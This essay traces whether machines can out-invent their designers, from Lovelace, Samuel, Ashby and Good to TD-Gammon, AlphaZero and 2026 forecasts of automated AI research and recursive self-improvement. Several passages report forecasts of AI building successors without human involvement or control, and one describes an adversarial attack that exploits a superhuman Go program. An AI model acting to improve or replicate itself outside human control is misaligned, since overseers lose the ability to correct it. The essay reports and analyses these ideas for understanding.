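# Can people build systems more inventive than themselves? The evidence, and how forecasts of automated AI research have been tested

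## What would it mean for a system to be more inventive than its designer?

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent his spare time in the 1950s teaching a computer to play checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. Samuel had supplied the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of features of a board position that might matter, but he didn't know how much each feature counted or whether it helped or hurt.

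Whether people can build systems more inventive than themselves is an old question that has become practical, because AI companies now use their own models to do research on the next ones. Inventive ability is the capacity to produce results that are both new and useful, as opposed to doing known things faster. Samuel did not think his program had this ability. In 1960 he wrote in *Science* that with a machine "nothing comes out which has not been put in", a passage reproduced on the website Today in Science History. Within about a year, he had claimed both that a machine could outplay its author and that it contributed nothing of its own. These claims are compatible, because a machine can outplay someone without originating anything.

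### Four ways to surpass a designer

The claim that a machine has surpassed its maker can mean any of four things, and arguments about it often switch between these meanings.

The least controversial way a system can exceed its designer is in speed or strength. A crane lifts more than the engineer who designed it, and a pocket calculator multiplies faster than anyone at the company that sells it, but people don't call either one inventive.

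A larger claim is that a machine is more skilled than its maker at a fixed task. Samuel reported this kind of result, in which someone sets the goal and the measure of success in advance and the machine scores higher than its maker.

A machine may also find something new to its maker. Samuel's program did this in a small way by arriving at weights he had not known for the features of the board. This is a low bar, since pupils regularly find things their teachers did not know, and what they find is often already in a book.

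The most demanding claim is that the machine finds something new to everyone. A recent example may be the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in the weekly AI newsletter *AI #196* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved it. He added that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This is a commentator's passing report, but if it holds, the result was new to Claude's designers and to every mathematician.

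To call a system more inventive than its designer is to claim that it finds new and useful results the designer would not have found, given the same problem and a reasonable amount of time, and that it does so more than once. A result that is new to everyone is not enough. A program that tests enormous numbers one after another will eventually find a prime that nobody has seen, but the novelty comes only from speed. Its author understands the method completely and could carry it out by hand given enough centuries.

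### Who the designer is

The comparison was easy for Samuel's program because one man wrote it. But several teams at a company build a large language model, and its training data include a large share of what people have ever published.

Whether a system has out-invented its designer depends on whether we compare it with one engineer, her company, or all of humanity, even when the result is the same. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an AI agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) to make a training run cheaper. The agent changes the order of the training data, and the cost falls by 10%. The engineer had never heard of this trick, so the agent found something she didn't know. But if a colleague on another team tried the same change last spring, the agent found nothing new to the company. If nobody at the company knew the trick, but a 2019 conference paper in the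 agent's training data describes it, the trick was new to the company but not to humanity.

Forecasters make this choice too, usually in their definitions. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collected several dozen of these in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. *AI 2027* defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that matches the top human in the field, works faster, and costs so little that a company can run many copies of it. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden set their threshold for a whole company, which reaches it when AI can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines her thresholds for an entire sector. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people, and "supremacy" when productivity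 would rise if the people left.

A system could meet the single-researcher standard and fall far short of the others. The staff of a company know different things, catch one another's mistakes and divide up the work, so an AI that beats each of them in their own speciality may still produce less than all of them together. Conversely, thousands of AI copies, none as good as the best person on the staff, might together get more done than the whole department.

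### Tasks with a verifier and open-ended research

A verifier is a test that can grade a proposed solution without expert judgement. Examples are a proof checker, the result of a game, and the running time of a program whose output must stay the same. Open-ended research has no verifier, because someone must judge which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing.

Samuel picked draughts partly with this in mind. He wanted an activity with a definite goal, a measure of progress toward it whose direction the experimenter already knows, and definite rules. Games have such rules, Samuel wrote, but "many problems of economic importance do not". The measure matters because learning improves whatever it rewards. In his program, Samuel set by hand the sign that made having more pieces than the opponent good. If he had reversed it, he noted, the program would have become better and better at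 "give-away" draughts, in which the aim is to lose pieces.

With a verifier, a system can also make discoveries by quickly generating a million candidate solutions, nearly all of them worthless, and keeping the one that passes. People less able than the system can confirm the result, since running a proof checker takes far less talent than finding the proof. Open-ended work, such as proposing research, has neither advantage. Someone has to read the proposals to find the good ones, and the natural judges of whether a proposal beats the designer's own ideas are the designer and the designer's peers. They may miss a good idea they can't understand or accept a bad one that suits their taste.

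In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam bases much of his argument on this difference. He expects AI to become superhuman wherever machines can produce unlimited training data and check it in software, without waiting for people or the physical world. His examples are chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming. He thinks superhuman ability in mathematics does not automatically bring superhuman judgement elsewhere.

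AI research contains both kinds of work. Making training code run faster is close to draughts, because a clock can measure the result. Deciding which of ten lines of research should get the company's computers for the next three months is nothing like draughts, and at present people make those decisions. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, although several leading companies report that AI writes most of their new code.

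*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a model that shows how much a forecast can depend on this distinction. The model divides research judgement into two skills. One is telling whether a gain in a small experiment will survive at full scale, which a laboratory can check by running the full-scale version. The other is telling whether a gain on the chosen metric reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model forecasts AI that outperforms the top human experts in June 2027. If AI's judgement of real value improves by only 0.5 standard deviations a year at that pace, the date moves 20 months later, to February 2029. The argument for the lower rate is that such judgement is hard to measure and to protect from gaming. This is plausible, but it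 is only an argument, and the size of the gap between the two rates is a guess.

### Automation, acceleration and recursive self-improvement

Three terms are common in this debate. AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research tasks that people used to do. AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI's contribution speeds up AI progress. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an improved system is also better at making the next improvement.

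The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, covers the same ground in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026. The primer uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI: writing and running code, fixing research infrastructure, carrying out experiments and, in some projects, proposing and testing ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI, so there may be a feedback loop. The primer reserves "recursive self-improvement" for when that loop is fully automated, with no human intervention.

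An imaginary company shows why the three need separate names. It releases a new model every twelve months and keeps its computers running experiments day and night.

A company could hand all its programming to an AI agent and still take twelve months to build its next model, as it did before. The acceleration factor would be 1 because the bottleneck was computing power. The computers were already running at full capacity, and the researchers would still choose the same experiments.

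Now suppose the agent also spots hopeless experiments before they run, and the next model arrives after six months, for an acceleration factor of 2. If the new model is better at legal work and French but no better at spotting hopeless experiments, the model after it also takes six months, as does every later one. Progress stays at twice its original speed, so there is acceleration but no recursive self-improvement.

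If each new model is also better at choosing experiments, the intervals might shrink from six months to four and then three, which is recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement can also level off. If the gains shrink, the intervals might go from six months to five, then to four and three-quarters, and then hardly change. People could choose the goals and approve each step throughout. A company could also remove every person from the process and get successors that are no better at research than their predecessors, which would meet AISI's definition but not the one above.

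The first half of the example has a rough real counterpart. Naam compared OpenAI's recent internal figures with its averages for 2025. Researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per person, and engineers shipped about 7 times as many lines of code. Researchers also ran 1.6 times as many experiments per person. As he says, this is not a controlled experiment, and running 1.6 times as many experiments does not mean that a laboratory is improving its AI 1.6 times as fast.

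Some definitions of automation include acceleration. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines "AI R&D automation" as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research. By that definition, the company whose programming agent changed nothing about its schedule has not automated anything, and any evidence of automation is automatically evidence of acceleration. AISI's usage rightly leaves open whether automation speeds up progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it much less clear how far this will speed up AI's capabilities.

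Anthropic's safety policy sets a numerical threshold for acceleration, which has two parts according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must reach, or the company must expect it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, since a company that buys more chips will also speed up. METR's investigators estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

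People disagree even more about the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". Researchers at METR (2026) found that everyone uses it to mean some feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. Some writers apply the term to any such feedback, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to a process that runs without people. In their own economic models, the researchers stopped using it as a technical term and asked how strong the feedback is and whether it can sustain an acceleration. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, wants to go back to the narrower sense that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, in which a single running AI rewrites the algorithm it runs on, which excludes an AI that trains a separate successor.

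Repeating an improvement loop is not by itself evidence that a system is more inventive than its designer. Engineers can run the same tuning procedure on a system a hundred times and improve the system without improving the procedure. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) tests studies by whether they show gains in the way a system produces its later improvements. Some studies pass this test in limited settings, but none yet establishes self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

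### Why forecasts depend on the answer

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers identified the premise this argument needs, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Both passages are in Cunningham's collection. Most forecasts of very fast AI progress still depend on some version of this premise. They assume that AI will become more inventive than its designers in at least one field, building AI.

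Some forecasts now put it within a few years. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement. In late November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that systems able to build themselves without human control were bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

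Some of these forecasts do not require systems more inventive than their designers. Davidson and Houlden's threshold involves systems that are only as capable as the people they replace. Thirty of them for each researcher, working at 30 times human speed, would supply 900 times the labour. The forecast at that stage assumes that a vast quantity of ordinary research will turn up ideas that a small quantity would not, and it fails if something other than labour is the real limit. METR's researchers say that limits on data, on computing power for training and running models, or on experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

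The experts at CSET's workshop reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. They started from different assumptions about how AI research works, and the workshop's organisers doubted that new data on automation would be enough to resolve the disagreement. For example, one participant might think that research mostly requires running many experiments well, while another thinks that it depends on a few people's judgement about which experiments to run. These two can draw opposite conclusions from the same figure for AI-written code.

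## Does any argument show that a designer cannot be surpassed?

The best-known argument that a machine cannot out-invent its maker dates from 1843, about a century before the electronic computer. That year Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. In Note G, which the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. In the longer extract on Libarynth's page *the analytical engine*, she wrote that its job was to help people make available "what we are already acquainted with".

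Lovelace still thought highly of the engine. If someone could express the rules of harmony in its symbols, she wrote in a passage that Fuegi and Francis, in *Lovelace & Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 'Notes'*, quote, it might compose music "of any degree of complexity or extent". So she did not think that a complicated or unfamiliar output counted as originating something. Her remark can be written as an argument with four premises:

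1. A machine does only what people order it to do.
2. People can order only what they know how to do.
3. People who know how to do something already possess its results.
4. To originate something is to produce a result that the people giving the orders did not possess.

It follows that a machine originates nothing. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

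### Turing's two replies

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, discussed Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first rejected premise 3, that knowing how to do something means possessing its results. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not carefully worked out what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. But a person can know the rules of chess without knowing the best opening move.

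Turing expected a critic to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that being surprised by a book or another person takes the same creative act. That is fair, but it doesn't prove much about inventiveness. A pocket calculator also gives its owners answers they didn't have, even though most of them could work those answers out with a pencil.

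In his second, stronger reply, Turing disputes premise 2, that people can order only what they know how to do. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then teaching it. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil. Premise 1 still holds in a weaker form, because the machine obeys fixed rules. But those rules describe how it changes in response to experience, and the designer can write them without knowing what the machine will learn.

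Turing compared this to evolution, with the child machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected the process to be faster because an experimenter can think about which changes to try.

### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worked out this idea in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* He asked whether a machine could develop a deeper strategy than its designer could have given it. He did not count wins that came from examining more moves per second, since those would show only that the machine calculated faster.

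The editor's introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that reprints Ashby's work, connects the question to the argument from design for the existence of God, which takes it as self-evident that a made thing cannot show more design than its maker put in. Ashby denied this for machines that can learn from their own experience. A random source, such as electrical noise, varies how a chess machine plays, and the machine keeps the variations that win. After many games it may have a strategy that the designer never had and can't explain. By contrast, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* points out that a chess computer whose programmer has listed every good move cannot play better than the programmer.

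The extra design comes from the games. The designer supplied a rule for keeping what works, and the outcomes of the games supplied the information about what works. In Ashby's account, the true designer of such a machine is the person who built it together with the environment it learned from. This partly supports Lovelace, since everything that comes out of the machine was put in, but some of it came from the environment rather than the designer.

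In 1956, Ashby quantified the idea by measuring choices in bits. One bit settles a choice between two options, so 20 bits can settle a choice among 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. Ashby regarded solving a problem as making such a choice. He argued that new ideas are easy to generate, since a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube will produce as many as anyone wants, and that a genius is unusual for rejecting the bad ones.

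In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby answered the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it select. Medieval engineers could have argued just as confidently that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because his small effort releases the much larger energy stored in it. Ashby thought selection could be amplified in the same way. If he chooses between two plumbers, he makes a one-bit choice, and his secretary then makes a 15.6-bit choice by finding that plumber's number among 50,000 others.

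The secretary example is a little too easy because it depends on a directory that somebody else compiled. A better example is the thermostat in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A water bath needs its temperature corrected up or down 100 times a day, which comes to 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of choice, the thermostat makes about 36 times that many bits of choice in a year. Ashby called this "supplementation" because the designer draws on another plentiful source, in this case the bath, whose temperature the thermostat measures.

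A designer who can supply only a pass/fail test is in a similar position. Suppose one of a million possible circuits works, and she has no idea which. She builds a machine that tries them one after another and stops at the first success, which takes about half a million trials on average. The record of passes and failures identifies the circuit, so it contains all 20 bits needed to pick it out of the million, none of which she knew at the start.

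Ashby had already built something like this. His homeostat consisted of four connected electrical boxes, each with a needle meant to rest in the centre. When the needles strayed, the machine changed its own connections, drawing on about 300,000 combinations taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles settled. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combinations would succeed.

How quickly a machine can surpass its designer by searching depends on how much it learns from each test. Ashby imagined a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. Testing every combination would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second.

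The test also has to capture what the designer wants. Ashby hoped that his amplifier would solve social problems, and he suggested asking it for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. A police state could meet all three conditions. His argument is much weaker for open-ended research, where nobody can write down a complete test. A machine might still search better than its designer, but it needs some other way to tell which results are good.

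### Wiener against Samuel

Samuel's draughts program was a working example of what Ashby had described, and it became central to a dispute in *Science*. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, started the dispute in May 1960 with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective. His evidence was draughts programs like Samuel's. People who had played against them reported original tactics, and Wiener also saw originality in how the programs weighted the elements of their strategy.

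He admitted that the programs were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout. He also accepted that people might in principle understand everything a machine does, but they might understand it years too late, after the machine had finished its task.

Samuel replied in September, denying that a machine contributes anything of its own. In the passage on Today in Science History, he wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives by following the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

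The two men agreed about what the program did but disagreed about what counts as putting something into a program. Samuel counted everything that follows from the programmer's rules, even if nobody could have predicted it. In that sense, Euclid put every theorem of his geometry into his axioms, including those that nobody proved for two thousand years. On this reading, Samuel's claim is true, but it doesn't limit what a machine can discover. If he meant that the programmer must already have had the ideas, his own program was a counterexample, because it found weights he did not know.

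People's ideas have origins too, in genes, teachers, books and experience. If having a traceable origin means that a machine originates nothing, the same holds for people, unless human will is an exception. Samuel's last sentence shows that his position depended on that exception. He may have been right about human will, but that wouldn't show whether a machine will find better results than people do.

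Samuel remained critical of Wiener. In a 1962 abstract he called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. But he said the 1952 paper made the opposite mistake of underrating computers, by treating what was difficult for them as impossible.

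### No free lunch

The strongest formal version of Lovelace's doubt comes from David Wolpert and William Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). In their setting, a problem assigns a score to each option, and a method searches for good scores without testing the same option twice. They proved that every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a given size.

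A small example shows why. Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and each either passes or fails, which gives eight possible problems. A method that tries A, then B, then C finds a pass on its first test in four of the eight problems, within two tests in six, and within three tests in seven. A method that starts with C and uses elaborate reasoning to choose its next option gets the same counts, as does picking at random, on average. Across the eight problems, a result for one option carries no information about the others, so for every problem in which the reasoning helps, there is another in which it hurts by the same amount.

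The theorems seem to undermine the case for Ashby's machine. If no search method is better than any other on average, a machine that beats its designer must have a method that suits the problem. Someone had to fit the method to the problem, most obviously the designer. If it was the designer, the machine's advantage was knowledge that the designer put in.

The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Nearly all the problems in Wolpert and Macready's average have no pattern, like a million coin tosses written in a row. In engineering, similar designs usually perform similarly, so testing one wing helps predict how a slightly longer one will perform. Ashby made this point in 1956, using aircraft design as an example, and added that after two centuries of science people rarely faced a problem they knew nothing about.

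Later theorists showed that the result holds for a set of equally likely problems exactly when, for each problem in the set, the set also contains every problem made by shuffling the same scores among the options. Very few sets meet this condition. With ten pass/fail options there are 1,024 possible problems, and only about one in 10<sup>305</sup> of the sets that can be made from them qualifies. This doesn't prove that the problems people care about fail the condition, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all met it. Some do, such as the search for one working circuit among a million with nothing to suggest where it is, where no method beats testing the circuits one by one.

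The theorems also can't be used to rank people above the things they build, which I think settles the question of designers. They apply to any searcher, including a human brain. If they showed that a machine can't be better than its designer on average over all possible problems, they would also show that the designer can't be better than the machine, or better than choosing by coin toss.

The theorems rule out a system that is better than everyone at every conceivable problem. They also imply that a system needs some assumptions that fit the world. But a short assumption such as "similar designs perform similarly" doesn't contain the solution to any particular problem, so a designer can build it in and still learn something from the result. Ashby argues in *What is an intelligent machine?* that people and computers alike can choose better than chance only by receiving and processing information.

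### Good's intelligence explosion

If a machine can surpass its designer, it might design a machine that surpasses it in turn. Good predicted this intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument assumes that people build an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He thought this more likely than not to happen in the twentieth century, but it didn't. Because he assumed what Lovelace denied, his argument doesn't answer her, but Turing's and Ashby's do.

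Good then observed that designing machines is one of these intellectual activities, so the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. His definition supports this conclusion only for individuals. Companies build the machines, so the definition would have to cover companies too.

Finally, he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The explosion is the weakest step, because the improvements could get smaller even if each machine can design a better one. Turing had seen this issue in 1950, when he compared minds to a nuclear pile. He suggested that in most minds, an idea from outside produces on average less than one new idea, so the process dies out. A few minds might be above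 the critical size, so that one idea leads to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be above it too, but didn't claim to know.

David Chalmers restated the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) and argued separately for the step to each of three levels: AI at least as intelligent as people, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

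To get from the human level to the level above it, Chalmers relied on an "extendible method", a way of building intelligence that people can improve to get more of it. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the method to get a much cleverer child. Chalmers thought that programming or machine learning probably would be extendible. That was a reasonable assumption about engineering in 2010, but his argument doesn't prove it.

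Chalmers used the proportionality thesis described earlier, that design ability grows in step with intelligence, to get from there to the highest level. Suppose a system is 10% more capable than its designer. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, capability passes double after eight generations and keeps growing. If each gain is half the one before, so that 10% is followed by 5% and then 2.5%, capability never gets more than about 21% above the starting point. Every system in both sequences surpasses its designer. The logic of the argument does not favour either sequence, and Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns were a serious way to resist it. He also listed what he called defeaters, such as wars, resource shortages and a decision by people not to go ahead. Economists' growth equations for this question need measured values for the same returns.

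### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, rejected Good's view that invention happens inside a mind, so that a better mind invents more. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that invention is the work of whole cultures. In his account, a human brain without language, schooling, books and tools solves few problems, and most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional. He held that no individual has ever designed anything more intelligent than himself. Civilisation does improve itself, because its tools help it to make better tools, but it does so gradually, and each advance runs into new bottlenecks. His example was science, which he said had progressed roughly linearly while the resources going into it grew exponentially. He also used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that there is no general intelligence,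 only intelligence fitted to particular problems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him later that year in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*. He set aside the theorems because the real world is highly ordered, and pointed out that human brains work far better than those of other primates in a huge range of environments, including many that evolution never prepared them for, such as the Moon. Brains therefore matter as well as culture, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home with books and tools does not become a scientist.

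Chollet's observation that nobody has designed anything more intelligent than themselves was true when he wrote it, but it is weak evidence that the task is impossible, because people have been attempting it for only a few decades. A process without any intelligence has also produced something intelligent. In Ashby's example, genes contain far too little information to specify an adult brain in detail, so they specify an embryo that can learn, and the environment supplies the rest.

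The view that invention belongs to cultures doesn't clearly favour people. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with knowledge that people have accumulated. A company can also run thousands of copies that share their findings, and such a group may become something like a culture of its own. On this view, the question is whether a culture that includes such systems invents more than one without them, and how much the people in it still contribute.

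These replies don't refute Chollet's point about bottlenecks. Even a brilliant system may have to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to produce chips, and science may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. These obstacles limit how fast systems improve, but they don't prevent a machine from inventing something its designer could not have.

No argument considered here shows that a designer can't be surpassed, and Ashby's shows that a system can surpass its designer by learning from results the designer never had. How far a given system gets depends on how many trials it can run, how much it learns from each one, and whether its test rewards what people wanted. Whether gains grow or shrink from one generation to the next also has to be measured.

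## Have programs outdone their makers in games and engineering?

Samuel's draughts program outplayed him, but in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) he described the programmer, meaning himself, as "not a very good checker player". He had also consulted some of the best players in the world, but most of them couldn't put what they knew into words he could use.

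### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel gave the program a method for looking several moves ahead and a list of 38 features of a position, such as how freely each side could move. The program used 16 of these at a time, multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results to score the position.

To learn the weights, the program scored each position twice, once directly and once after looking ahead. Samuel treated the second score as the better estimate, because a rough scoring rule does less harm when the program looks further ahead. If the second score was higher, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it.

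The program practised by playing against itself, as Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring, in case Alpha was stuck. The program also replaced features that seemed to matter little with others from the reserve list. In a first series of 28 games, it went from extremely poor play to what Samuel called better than average, though its progress was erratic.

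The program learned which of Samuel's features mattered and how much, but it could not generate new ones. Samuel had looked for a way to let it do so, and eight years later he still listed this inability as a glaring defect on which he had made no progress. People had supplied all the basic ideas about draughts, which gives some support to Samuel's side of the dispute with Wiener.

The program became famous for a single game in 1962, when it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's newsletter called Nealey one of the nation's foremost players, but IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, whose account appears in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, later checked the game with Chinook, his much stronger program. Nealey lost a drawn position by giving up the last piece guarding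 his back row. Samuel's program then blundered, which gave Nealey another chance to draw, but he missed it.

Nealey won the rematch, played by post, with one win and five draws. Schaeffer writes that in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the world champion, Walter Hellman, and his challenger, Derek Oldbury. Samuel dates the Hellman match to 1965 and reports a hurried fifth game that ended in a draw. On either account, the program was better than its author but well below the best players.

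### TD-Gammon

Three decades later, Tesauro built a program at IBM, TD-Gammon, that played backgammon nearly as well as the best players in the world (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). It was a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable weights. On each turn, it estimated the expected result from each position it could move to and chose the move with the best estimate. The weights were random at first, so its play was too, and some early games lasted thousands of moves.

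The network learned from the difference between one estimate and the next. Suppose it expects to win 60% of the time from one position and 52% after the next move. The first estimate was probably too high, so the program changes the weights to lower it. For each output of the network, the rule is:

w<sub>t+1</sub> − w<sub>t</sub> = α (Y<sub>t+1</sub> − Y<sub>t</sub>) Σ<sub>k=1..t</sub> λ<sup>t−k</sup> ∇<sub>w</sub>Y<sub>k</sub>

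Here w stands for the weights, Y<sub>t</sub> for the estimate at move t, and α for the size of the correction. The gradient ∇<sub>w</sub>Y<sub>k</sub> is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at move k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

Given only the raw board and 200,000 games against itself, the network reached a strong intermediate level. It matched Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on games between experts. He then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, which encoded expert concepts, and the resulting network easily surpassed both.

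Tesauro measured his backgammon program, TD-Gammon, against top players rather than against himself. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Kit Woolsey, then among the world's top players, thought its judgement of positions was far better than his own, although people still beat it in some technical endings.

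TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For about 30 years, nearly all had played certain opening rolls, such as a 2 and a 1, by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of gaining a strong point. The program rated splitting the two rearmost pieces higher. A few players tried this after Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, and within three years slotting had almost vanished from tournaments.

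The analysis was a "rollout", in which the program plays each option to the end thousands of times with different dice. Using TD-Gammon's own play to show that its move is better is somewhat circular. But other programs' rollouts had proved reliable even when those programs played only moderately well, and players who tried the split also did well in tournaments.

Tesauro thought backgammon suited his method unusually well because the dice forced the program to visit many kinds of position. In a game without chance, a program that plays only itself may settle into a terrible strategy that succeeds against its own narrow style, as had happened in draughts and Go.

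### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind, a British AI company owned by Google, overcame this difficulty in Go. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. The team's strongest player, Aja Huang, was a good amateur who could not have challenged Lee. The team supplied the rules, about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and a search method. AlphaGo first learned to predict the human moves and then improved by playing against itself.

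In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play in such a position. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move about once in 10,000 times, but played it because its search and self-play pointed to a better result. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but the stone proved well placed for the fighting later in the game. Lee won the fourth game with an equally unlikely move, after which AlphaGo played badly.

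AlphaGo had started from human games, so much of its skill could still be credited to people. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules. After three days of self-play, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later replaced some of them with its own variations.

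AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. In chess, it played about 44 million training games in nine hours. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

Speed clearly mattered in AlphaZero's training, when it played 44 million games. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. But during a game against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. Its training had given it better judgement about which positions were worth examining.

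Programs that play at a superhuman level can still lose to unusual opponents. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a leading Go program built on AlphaZero's methods. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo responded too late. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was too weak to beat ordinary amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without a computer's help.

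### What people learned from the programs

If a program finds something people did not know, people may be able to learn it. Minkyu Shin and colleagues looked for evidence of such learning in 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each move with its alternatives. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also departed from earlier games more often, and their new moves were better than the new moves of earlier years.

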